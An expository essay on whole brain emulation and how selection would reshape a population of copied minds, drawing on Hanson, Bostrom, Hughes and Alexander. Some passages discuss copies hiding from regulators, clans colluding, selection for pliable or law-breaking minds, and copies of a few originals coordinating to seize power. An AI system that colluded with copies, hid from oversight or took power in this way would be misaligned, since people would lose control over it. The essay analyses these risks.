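# Which personalities multiply when human minds can be copied

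## What copying a mind means and how selection works among copies

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Technicians would scan a particular person's brain, record its cells and the connections between them, and build a computer model that handles signals as that brain did. A good enough model would talk, remember and work much as the person would have. Nobody has done this for a human being, but economists and philosophers have argued over the consequences since the 1990s, largely because whoever held the file could copy the mind like any other program.

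Copying minds would change who makes up a population. Human parents take decades to raise children, who turn out differently from them. A mind in software could multiply as fast as people could find computers to run it, and every copy would start with the same memories, skills and temperament. Copies of the few people who multiplied fastest could become most of the population. Writers disagree about who those people would be, and have suggested workaholics, the docile, the self-sacrificing, the ruthless and the unusually reliable.

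### Two routes to an imitation

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early account of how emulation might come about in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that researchers learn how small units of the brain behave, such as synapses or single cells, but not how the whole is organised. They then take a real brain apart, identify each unit, its state and its connections, and run a "good enough" model of every unit on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. He called the result an "upload" and later an "em"; the usual word now is *emulation*.

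*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. A diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

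The diary model is a crude case of the second route, which is to train a system on a record of what a person has written, said and decided until it behaves as the person would. An *imitation* here means any system that behaves as the person would, whether it comes from a scan or from training. Researchers have begun to measure how closely trained imitations match real people. The two routes could also be combined. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, considers training a cheaper neural network on the output of an emulation. It guesses that the network could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's responses at modest cost, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how someone's memories and beliefs develop over months or years.

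The *original* is the human from whom a line of copies descends, and a *clan* is all the copies of one original. Hanson described copying as producing two identical minds, which then diverge as their experiences differ. *Divergence* is the growth of the differences between them. A *saved state* is a stored snapshot of a mind from which its owner can start new, identical copies at any time.

### How far emulation had come by late 2026

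The largest existing brain map is of a fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map, or connectome, of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, while a 2024 map of a female fly's brain covers about 140,000. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly has.

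Researchers have reconstructed only fragments of mammal brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of a mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample at the resolution of single synapses is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

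Simulating a brain takes more information than a map of its connections provides. The best-known working model of a fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, takes from the map only which neurons connect and at how many points. Another model predicts the chemical messenger at each synapse, and all neurons share the same threshold and time constants, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Even so, when the modellers activate the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some were correct, but others were wrong.

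In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this kind of model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company hopes to upload a mouse next and eventually a human-scale brain, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Eon presented its work in a video and a blog post, which neuroscientists found inadequate. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought the published material did not support the claim, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the method, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). In September the male fly map set off a second round of demonstrations, with virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that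 "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

Mineault also observes that fly brains differ little from one fly to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A map of a typical fly brain may therefore explain much about flies in general, but a map of a typical human brain would tell us little about why one person is scrupulous and another cheats. No existing simulation is a copy of a particular individual. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a worm with about 300 neurons. The simulated worm can crawl but cannot learn.

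Matching the brain's size is easier. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. But the physicist Thomas Nowotny, whom Tangermann quotes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, warns that reaching this size does not make a network a simulation of the brain. The model of nearly ten million mouse neurons in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* draws on pooled databases, so it does not reproduce the mind of any particular mouse.

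Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects the first human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years. Early emulations would be expensive. The LessWrong essay estimates that a single real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, making its work 40 to 200 times as expensive as a senior professional's. (The essay's author worked with a language model and offers these as rough estimates.) The cost would have to fall a long way before there could be a large working population of emulations. Imitations trained on behaviour would be much cheaper to run, since the chips for one emulation could instead run a thousand or more instances of a leading language model. If selection among copies ever matters in practice, it may well matter first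 among imitations.

### The hope behind copying trusted people

Part of the interest in copying minds comes from AI safety. A helpful machine could be built to infer what people want from their behavior and then pursue it, but if the inference is slightly wrong, a capable machine will pursue the wrong goal just as efficiently. An imitation of a decent, careful person looks safer because it does what that person would do, including stopping to ask, and has no separately inferred goal to get wrong. Schons writes in the Asimov Press essay that he came to brain emulation mainly for such reasons, and that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain of them.

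*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is even more skeptical. Engineers can inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than a person, and people are not obviously more trustworthy. Even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances it would face.

These objections are serious, but suppose they all fail. A hundred honest people volunteer, the copies are perfect, and no copy ever changes. The hope is then sound for those hundred. But if 99 of them have ten copies each and the last has a million, more than 99.9% of the population are copies of one person, and the volunteers' average virtue is almost no guide to the population's. We need to know who that person is and why they were copied so much more than the others.

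### Three ways for a population to change

A population of imitations can come to differ from the people it came from in three ways, and they are easy to run together.

Someone has to choose which people to copy. An employer will look for skill, and a government perhaps for loyalty. Candidates select themselves before either one chooses, because all the practical scanning methods currently foreseen destroy the brain, and people who would agree to that are an unusual sample of humanity.

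Then some copies get copied more than others. This is *selection*, a change in a population's make-up that happens even if no member changes. Suppose one copy in ten would cheat a client when nobody is looking, and for some reason owners copy the cheats twice as often as the rest. After one round the cheats are 18% of the population, and after five rounds they are 78%, even though no copy has become less honest.

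Finally, copies change after copying. They learn, tire, take on the habits of their work, and may edit themselves or be edited by their owners. Many errors in the emulation would also show only with time. The rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken seem sensitive to fine molecular detail. For example, antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a small genetic difference in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. The LessWrong essay infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably stay coherent and recognisably the same person, but that its temperament would drift, much as a person's does under long exposure to a drug.

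An owner who dislikes how a copy has changed can go back to a saved state, but this doesn't alter how many copies each clan has or fix a bad choice of original. Changes in a copy can also affect selection. If one copy out of a thousand happens to change in a profitable way, its owner can save it and copy that version from then on.

### Conditions for selection, and how fast it works

Selection needs three things: members of the population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (unequal copying). Hanson's 1994 argument was that software minds would meet these conditions at great speed. He thought that Darwinian pressure on human values still exists but works too slowly to keep up with economic change. Uploads would need no upbringing or schooling, so the limits on their reproduction,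 and with it on the evolution of their values, would become economic and political. (He expected wages to fall as a result.)

Copies differ from children most in what they inherit. A child gets a reshuffled half of each parent's genes and none of what either parent has learned. Breeders predict the offspring's advantage in a trait by multiplying the parents' advantage by the trait's heritability. If parents stand 10 points above average on a trait with a heritability of 0.4, their offspring will stand about 4 points above. Copies would stand the full 10 points above, and would also keep the parent's training, grudges and working habits. A copy would start out matching the original as exactly as the file does, and would become less like it only as the two diverged.

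Exact copying also keeps a person's traits together. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of traits, so a dairy farmer breeding cows can in time keep the milk yield and lose the bad temper. But if employers copy somebody because she is quick at contract law, her vanity and her kindness multiply at the same rate, though nobody chose them. While all the copies in a clan remain identical, selection can only change the relative sizes of clans.

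How fast the numbers shift is a matter of compound growth. Let a clan have *A* members and everyone else together *B*. In each round of copying the others multiply by some factor *g* and the clan by (1 + *s*)*g*, where *s* is its advantage. The ratio of *A* to *B*, which is the clan's odds against the rest, therefore grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per round, and after *n* rounds:

odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (1 + *s*)^*n*

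The factor *g* cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the whole population is growing rapidly, holding steady or shrinking, as long as the clan does better than the others by the same proportion.

A clan that starts as 1 member in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, and it reaches half the population when (1 + *s*)^*n* equals 999. With an advantage of 5%, the clan is still only about 3% of the population after 71 rounds, so its early growth is easy to miss. It reaches half after about 142 rounds and about 99.9% after about 284. With an advantage of 1%, reaching half takes about 694 rounds.

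What this means in years depends on the length of a round.

| Length of one round | Time to half the population, 5% advantage | Time to half the population, 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (a human generation) | about 3,550 years | about 17,350 years |
| 1 year | 142 years | 694 years |
| 1 month | about 12 years | about 58 years |
| 1 week | about 2.7 years | about 13 years |
| 1 day | under 5 months | about 1.9 years |

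Copying itself would rarely limit the speed of selection. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the synapses of one emulation fill 3 to 5 petabytes, and a link that carries a terabit a second would move 4 petabytes in about nine hours. Hardware is a tighter limit, since by the essay's central estimate all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. It is therefore better to think of a round of selection as the time before whoever pays for the machines reconsiders whom to run on them. That could be a year if the change requires building a data centre, or a day if it only requires stopping one clan's copies and starting another's on the same chips.

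The formula assumes that a clan's advantage stays constant, but it might not. Hanson thought that a large clan of copies could suffer in creative trades from thinking too much alike, while in work such as contract law a big stock of standard workers might gain from a shared reputation. In creative trades, the clan's advantage would shrink as it spread, and its share might level off well short of half. In contract law, the advantage could grow, and the clan would then spread faster than the table shows.

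### Trustworthy to whom

Whether copies would be less trustworthy than their originals depends on what "trustworthy" means. It can mean that a worker keeps her agreements and does what her employer tells her, or that she is safe for everyone because she does not abuse power when she could. Many people are trustworthy in both senses. But an accountant who conceals a fraud on his firm's instructions is reliable to the firm and dangerous to the public, while a colleague who reports it protects the public but is unreliable to the firm.

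Unequal copying will tend to affect these traits differently. Employers see reliability every working day and gain from it, so they have a reason to pay for more of it. Restraint with power shows only when someone could get away with misusing power, which is rare in most jobs, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the employer. So if reliable clans have a 5% advantage, we can work out how quickly reliability spreads, but what happens to restraint depends on whether the two traits go together among the originals. An employer who runs a thousand copies of an obedient clerk has good evidence about how they will handle the filing, but much less about what they would do once the firm could not operate without them.

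## Hanson's 1994 case: uploads who borrow money to copy themselves

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* in his first year as a graduate student in economics. He assumed light regulation, with people free to have themselves uploaded, uploads free to borrow money, and no limits on copying. Under these conditions, he expected wages to fall close to the cost of running a copy, and most workers to descend from the few people content to live on such wages.

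### The lawyer and the loan

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which she might if its wages and any money it starts with cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above her minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and body and repay the lender out of its earnings.

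Each lawyer therefore has a minimum expected income at which she will allow copies. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she keeps allowing copies, and each one adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the fee. Hanson concedes that most uploads might reject this reasoning. A few who accept it are enough to keep lowering the fee, because they can go on copying themselves after everyone else has stopped.

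According to a footnote in the paper, these wages are pay per unit of product, not per hour, so a willingness to live cheaply does not help a slow worker. Suppose three uploaded lawyers must each spend $18,000 a year on loan repayments, energy and support.

| Lawyer | Contracts a year | Income wanted beyond running costs | Minimum income | Lowest acceptable fee per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
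| Ana | 300 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $100 |
| Ben | 200 | $6,000 | $24,000 | $120 |
| Cleo | 800 | $30,000 | $48,000 | $60 |

If the fee starts at $300, all three make copies. Ben stops when it falls to $120 and Ana at $100, but Cleo's copies continue until it reaches $60. At that fee, Ana would earn $18,000, just enough to pay for her machine, and Ben could not pay for his. If clients buy 8 million contracts a year at $60, 10,000 copies of Cleo do all the work. There may be more lawyers than before, but nearly all of them are copies of Cleo, who insisted on the most comfortable life of the three.

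Suppose a fourth lawyer, Dina, is as fast as Cleo but wants only $2,000 beyond her running costs. Dina can accept $25 a contract, so her copies replace Cleo's. Among equally fast lawyers, the most frugal one wins. At this speed the fee cannot stay below $22.50, the subsistence wage, which covers only the machine.

Before Dina turns up, Cleo's clan has no rivals at fees between $60 and $100, so its members could agree to limit their numbers and hold the fee at $99. Hanson saw this possibility. His argument requires enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high, and he expected some clans to centralise their decisions about copying in order to control prices. In a later restatement, quoted by Econlib, he again assumes that willing copies are plentiful and have not organised. He adds that the extra pay for being clever or healthy should mostly vanish, since anyone can have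 as many copies of the cleverest worker as they like. This matches the example, where Dina is four times as fast as Ben but takes home less than he would have insisted on.

A successful clan can expand into other trades. Whenever the pay in a new trade covers the cost of learning it, lenders have a reason to fund a copy to train for it. The clan can then spread that cost over many copies, much as a software company does with its development costs. Hanson also thought that the earliest uploads might have a lasting advantage in experience and reputation, in which case billions of copies of the first few dozen people could fill almost every kind of job. Being scanned early could then matter as much as being willing to work for the lowest pay. Many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people who had their bodies or brains frozen at death, if permission to dissect them were easier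 to get.

The writer Damien Broderick asked Hanson on a mailing list whether the price of hardware matters, since an upload might need a supercomputer or might run on a good home machine. Hanson (1998), in *Re: overpopulation - more*, answered that such details affect the size of the machines and of the first population, but do not change the prediction of subsistence wages. That seems right once copies can earn enough to cover their costs. Until then the process cannot start, because at the running costs estimated for early emulations, no lawyer could repay the loan she took out to copy herself.

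### Which values would spread

Hanson uses "values" to mean all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions. He concedes that few people who would make productive uploads today would work at subsistence wages. If values stayed fixed, wages would stay well above subsistence. But people who refuse low wages stop being copied, so the population comes to consist mostly of capable people who, in his phrase, "value life even when life is hard". Once the most extreme of the original volunteers dominate the population, values can change further only as fast as copies change with age or adjust to their circumstances.

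Lenders would speed this up. At a fee of $60, a copy of Cleo has nothing left after covering her running costs and wants, while a copy of Dina has $28,000 a year left. A lender who expects the fee to fall will lend to Dina now, long before competition has driven Cleo out. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Pliability matters because conditions may get worse during the loan, and a borrower who can learn to tolerate them will keep paying. He also mentioned cruder methods, such as trying drugs or even torture on a copy and starting again from the same saved state if they fail. He did not advocate these methods, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

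Lenders might easily find willing borrowers. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that little selection is needed if a large share of people would accept having copies that work for low wages. Another suggestion in the discussion is that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf. Their agreement would be a poor basis for a loan, because the copy would be just as egoistic about its own comfort and would owe a debt it would never have taken on for itself. A careful lender would want someone who agrees before being copied and still agrees after waking up as the copy.

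Hanson expected the advantage to go to clans that get the highest long-term return on their money, whether they spend it on copies, new skills or even leisure. Clans reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the wealth and population. Clans that copy themselves because they like being numerous would do well at first, but they would spend money on copies that earn less than they cost, and so would also end up with less wealth and fewer members. For the same reason, Hanson expected uploads to give up only what did not pay for itself in long-term productivity, rather than become as poor as possible.

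Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose it costs $10,000 to make a copy for a speculative venture, and the venture has one chance in ten of earning $200,000. Nine times out of ten, the copy runs out of money and loses its computer. Someone who regards that as dying will refuse. Someone else may accept Hanson's suggestion that it is no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because only the experience since the last copy is lost. A clan of such people can try the venture hundreds of times and roughly double its money. They would value life in a rather special sense, since they would think a hard life good enough to start but would not much mind when it ended.

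### Bold with one copy, careful with the clan

Hanson sets a limit to this tolerance in another footnote. He thought that people with a roughly logarithmic attitude to short-term gains and losses would do best in the long run. Such people value every doubling of their wealth equally, and they dislike losing half of it as much as they like doubling it.

The reason is that reinvested wealth multiplies. If a clan repeatedly stakes everything it has on a gamble that is equally likely to triple its wealth or cut it to a tenth, the mean factor per round is (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55. If many clans play ten rounds, their average wealth rises about eightyfold, but the median clan keeps only about a quarter of one percent of what it had, and only 17% of the clans are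 ahead. After a hundred rounds, about one clan in 5,000 is ahead, and a few lucky clans hold almost all the wealth.

A logarithmic clan would stake about 31% of its wealth on the gamble each time, and would typically grow by about 8% a round.

The clan could do much better by spreading its wealth, because gains in one gamble would offset losses in another before the results multiply. If it divides everything equally between two independent gambles of this kind in each round, typical growth rises from 0.55 to about 0.92. With three it is about 1.15, and with a hundred about 1.54, almost the mean. A clan can therefore be reckless with each copy and cautious about its total wealth, which is how Hanson's claims about death and about risk fit together. But the gambles have to be independent. If a hundred copies of one mind all make the same mistake about the market, all their ventures fail.

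Later work supports the footnote. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offered a proof that a population with logarithmic risk preferences will almost certainly grow relative to one with any other attitude to risk. But *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes research showing that in real markets the best strategy also depends on prices, and therefore on what other investors do.

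### Hansson and Stuart on inherited preferences

Hanson cited *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) for the idea that reproduction shapes what people want. (Ingemar Hansson is a different economist.) *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* models an economy in which natural selection acts on preferences and the size of the population depends on what the economy can support. In the model's long run, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest reproductive success with the resources available, and the population is as large as its environment can sustain. People also behave as if they valued the wellbeing of every later generation as much as their own.

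Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that people in the model save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest steady level of consumption from one generation to the next. He points out that people in rich Western countries save much less than this, so the model is missing something, perhaps risks that strike everybody at once. In harsh environments, selection in the model favours a taste for work and saving and leads to thinly spread populations with a lot of capital per head, so it doesn't always lead to crowding and poverty.

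Hansson and Stuart's model leaves out sexual reproduction, as Rogers (1994) notes in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, so in this respect it suits copies better than it suits us. Rogers found that because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, people should give benefits one generation away about half the weight of benefits now, which corresponds to an interest rate of roughly 2% a year. This reason for impatience disappears with copies. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, drew the same lesson from work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors who are patient, have logarithmic risk preferences and hold accurate beliefs. Hanson foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability).

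Hansson and Stuart described the end result of selection but not how long selection takes to produce it. For the timing, Hanson relied on his own argument about the speed of copying.

### The debate with James Hughes

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario in Hanson's paper a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage two years later and objected on a mailing list. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) records the argument that followed. Hughes asked how the scenario differed from radical Social Darwinism, since it would weed out the uploads who might want unions or a minimum wage and keep those content with subsistence. Hanson replied that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation. Economists usually study a lightly regulated case first and then ask what different rules would change.

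Hughes had some grounds for his suspicion, since the 1994 abstract recommends accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, and the paper discusses hardly any other policy. But this doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct.

They disagreed more usefully about whether laws could change who gets copied. Hughes thought they could. He proposed limiting working hours, banning drugs that make workers loyal, and requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on their own enrichment. He was also willing to limit copying itself, arguing that people who do not yet exist have no right to be created.

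Hanson answered with an example in which the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100, and a man called John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Smith would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally, but only $10,000 to run 10,000 copies of himself, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, officials might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run uploads efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, which he favoured. Hanson doubted that regulation could push wages beyond about ten times their unregulated level. His example depends on very cheap hardware, though. If an upload cost $10,000 a year to run and the legal wage were $20,000, Smith could save at most half his wage bill, and he would have a much larger machine room to hide.

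Hanson and Hughes also could not agree on who would count as poor. If 10,000 copies of Dina each have $2,000 a year to spend beyond their running costs, they could be counted as 10,000 poor people or as one clan with $20 million a year. Hanson pointed out that if each copy is counted separately, taxing uploads to support unemployed humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor in any case, but he admitted that clans were a serious problem for democracy. He wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

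Hanson told Hughes that creating people is good if their lives are worth living. He did not mind the "repugnant conclusion" that a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a small, happy one. Critics on an internet forum later objected that wanting to live doesn't show that a life is good. One said it was easy to imagine people who want to go on living in misery, and another preferred better lives to more lives. Hanson replied that adding trillions of uploads with lives worth living to the humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him.

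This reply assumes the point in dispute. We normally treat someone's wish to go on living as evidence that their life is going well. But lenders in Hanson's economy would pick people because they accept a hard life, so their acceptance is much weaker evidence that the life is good. Hanson has been more tentative elsewhere. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him telling readers who would still disown such descendants after careful study that "I cannot confidently say you are wrong".

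### Repaying loans and being honest

Lenders care about what a copy charges, how well it works and whether it will put up with its life. They care about its honesty only because they want to be repaid, so this process selects for honesty indirectly. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse to lend to any member of a clan in which one copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the clan as a whole. Clans that keep their agreements would then get more credit and grow faster.

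So there is some pressure to be trustworthy to lenders. But it depends on the clan's future, because the usual threats against an individual would deter a copy much less. The worst that can happen to a copy that fails to pay is losing its computer, and Hanson expected selection to favour people who do not much mind that. A copy about to run out of money has little reason to behave unless it cares what happens to the rest of its clan. Hanson suggested in a footnote that the law might hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, preferably through fines, which clans could insure against. That might make clans watch their members closely, but it would not make a copy honest when its clan profits from dishonesty.

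The demand for pliable values is more worrying. An honest volunteer whose values adjust easily to hard conditions may also adjust to an employer who wants something covered up. Hanson doesn't discuss this, and endurance and scruple may well be separate traits. But if people who adjust easily to hardship are even slightly more likely to give up their scruples under pressure, lenders who select for pliability would unintentionally select for such people too.

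Badly enforced regulation could make matters worse. In Hanson's example, a law-abiding employer pays a hundred times as much for labour as John Smith does. If Smith is rarely caught breaking the law, his clan will spread quickly, and its members will all be people who break the law and keep quiet about it. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, made a similar prediction about crime in general, that even if predation is forbidden, the rare copies who stumble on a way to prey on others will suddenly multiply.

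Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize power by force. He compared this to short people rising up one night and killing the tall. This doesn't happen, he argued, because short people have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. He advised letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. Following this advice would reduce resentment, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests. Short people are numerous and very different from one another, which makes a conspiracy hard to organise. If the copies of a few dozen people held almost every job, each copy could make a good guess at what thousands of colleagues would do by asking what it would do itself.

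## Bostrom's 2004 case: competition that removes leisure and enjoyment

Hanson expected successful clans to give up whatever was not profitable in the long run. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) thought free competition could remove music, friendship, play and perhaps consciousness from a population, while its members kept getting cleverer and more productive.

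### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will continue to produce good outcomes. People who hold this view infer it from past progress. Evolution began with simple replicators and has produced minds, language and reason, and in the last few centuries technology has made billions of people healthier and richer.

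Bostrom objects that the progress so far may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life starts, it dies out before intelligent beings evolve. All intelligent beings would then live on the other planets and look back on a long record of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't tell from the record alone whether life usually succeeds or dies out.

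He puts more weight on a second objection, that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured it may not last. People today have far fewer children than they could. A man who wanted the most offspring would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, had nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites. Uploads could multiply much faster than that. Bostrom thought their numbers could double in days, far faster than any economy could grow. Incomes would then fall to near subsistence, as Hanson had argued. A state that guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt. The present, when many people can afford things that don't help them multiply, may be a brief exception.

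### Drudgery and outsourcing

Bostrom describes two ways competition could go wrong without any catastrophe. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds that multiply fastest do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They are conscious, but they have lost the love, jokes, art, sport and conversation that give much of human life its meaning.

In the other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hire specialist modules to do their thinking. An upload first stops doing arithmetic because a module does it more cheaply. Then she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run her private life according to her goals. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they spread. Anyone who insists on doing her own thinking is less efficient and loses business to those who don't. Eventually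 the economy may be rich and intricate but contain no complete minds and nobody who feels anything.

Bostrom admits that this might not happen. A mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed with, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect that, since the limits of human neurons shaped human minds.

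He calls minds *eudaemonic agents*, after the Greek word for flourishing, if they stay conscious and pursue such interests for their own sake. *Fitness-maximisers* do whatever multiplies their kind fastest. A fitness-maximiser might tell jokes, but only while doing so brought in work.

The eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die out, or they could live on undisturbed as a shrinking fraction of a growing population. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

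Selection alone could produce drudgery, if the most single-minded volunteers are copied most. But even they presumably enjoy something, so removing all enjoyment, or consciousness itself, would require someone to edit minds or take them apart.

### Which pleasures would pay their way

Some things people enjoy, most obviously rest, also make them better at their jobs. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) quotes figures from Hanson's later book on emulations showing that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes' rest restores it. A worker who takes these breaks will easily outproduce one who never stops.

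Saved states weaken this argument. As Alexander explains, an owner can give one copy a holiday, save its state, and start each day's workers from that snapshot. All of them remember a holiday, but almost no copy is on holiday at any given time. Play could also become rare if its main use is to teach, because copies start out already trained.

Art, wit and expensive parties may have lasted because they show off qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit. Bostrom doubts that this could preserve them among uploads. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads do not need mates to reproduce. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly would also give better evidence of its abilities than a party could, much as lenders today rely on bank statements rather than Rolex watches. Some displays are also not worth keeping, such as the contests at potlatch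 ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

Whether emulations would be happy is harder to judge, and Bostrom (2014) does not claim to know. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the chapter of *Superintelligence* on worlds with many competing powers, he points out that owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Emulations would have whichever mood made them most productive, so we can't work out how they would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. People today rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate cheerfulness was useful to our ancestors. But it may have been useful mainly for impressing other people, and a sullen fear of making mistakes may suit most office work better. Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose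 next break will come in 49 years, when she dies. He also allows that the best mood for most jobs could be "joyful eagerness", in which case an economy of emulations might be close to paradise.

Beautiful surroundings would probably survive, since virtual ones cost very little. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* objected that minds that care about luxury would lose to minds that don't. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right, because a pleasure that takes no money or attention doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

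### How large a handicap has to be

If a pleasure reduces earnings, the outcome depends heavily on who owns the hardware. An emulation might rent a machine for $18,000 a year and be able to earn exactly that by working all the time. If she spends a twentieth of her time on chess, and the chess does not improve her work, she earns $17,100 and cannot pay the rent. At this subsistence wage, even a tiny loss of earnings is fatal. If full-time work paid $20,000, she could play chess for a tenth of her time and still pay the rent.

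An emulation who owns her hardware is much safer. Suppose half of a population of owners reinvest all their returns, and the other half spend 10% on enjoyment and so grow 10% more slowly. Each time the first group doubles, the second falls behind by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. After thirty doublings, which would turn a thousand minds into about a trillion, the second group has fallen from half the population to 11%. If they spend only 1%, they still make up 45%.

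The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so thirty doublings would take about 450 years. Alexander reports that Hanson thought an economy of emulations might double every year, month, week or even day. At one doubling a week, thirty would take about seven months. But growth on this scale cannot continue for long. For the second group to fall to one in a thousand, the first would have to double about a hundred times, multiplying it by more than 10^30. Bostrom notes that even colonists spreading at the speed of light could not find new resources at an exponential rate. Once growth stops, owners who live within their income stop falling behind, as long as nobody robs them.

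Bostrom doubted that property would stay safe for so long, and he expected some eudaemonic agents to lose their taste for leisure and enjoyment over time. Either problem would hurt them more than modest spending on pleasure. If 1% of them turn into fitness-maximisers in each round of copying and none turn back, only about 37% of any eudaemonic clan will still have that taste after a hundred rounds, even if enjoyment is free.

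### Alexander on sacrificing every other value

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) extended the argument well beyond uploads. He uses the name Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children, for competition that nobody controls. Suppose people competing for one thing can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up do well, and the others have to follow or drop out. Eventually everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi summarises one of Alexander's examples, an island where the only rats to survive are those that do nothing but compete and consume.

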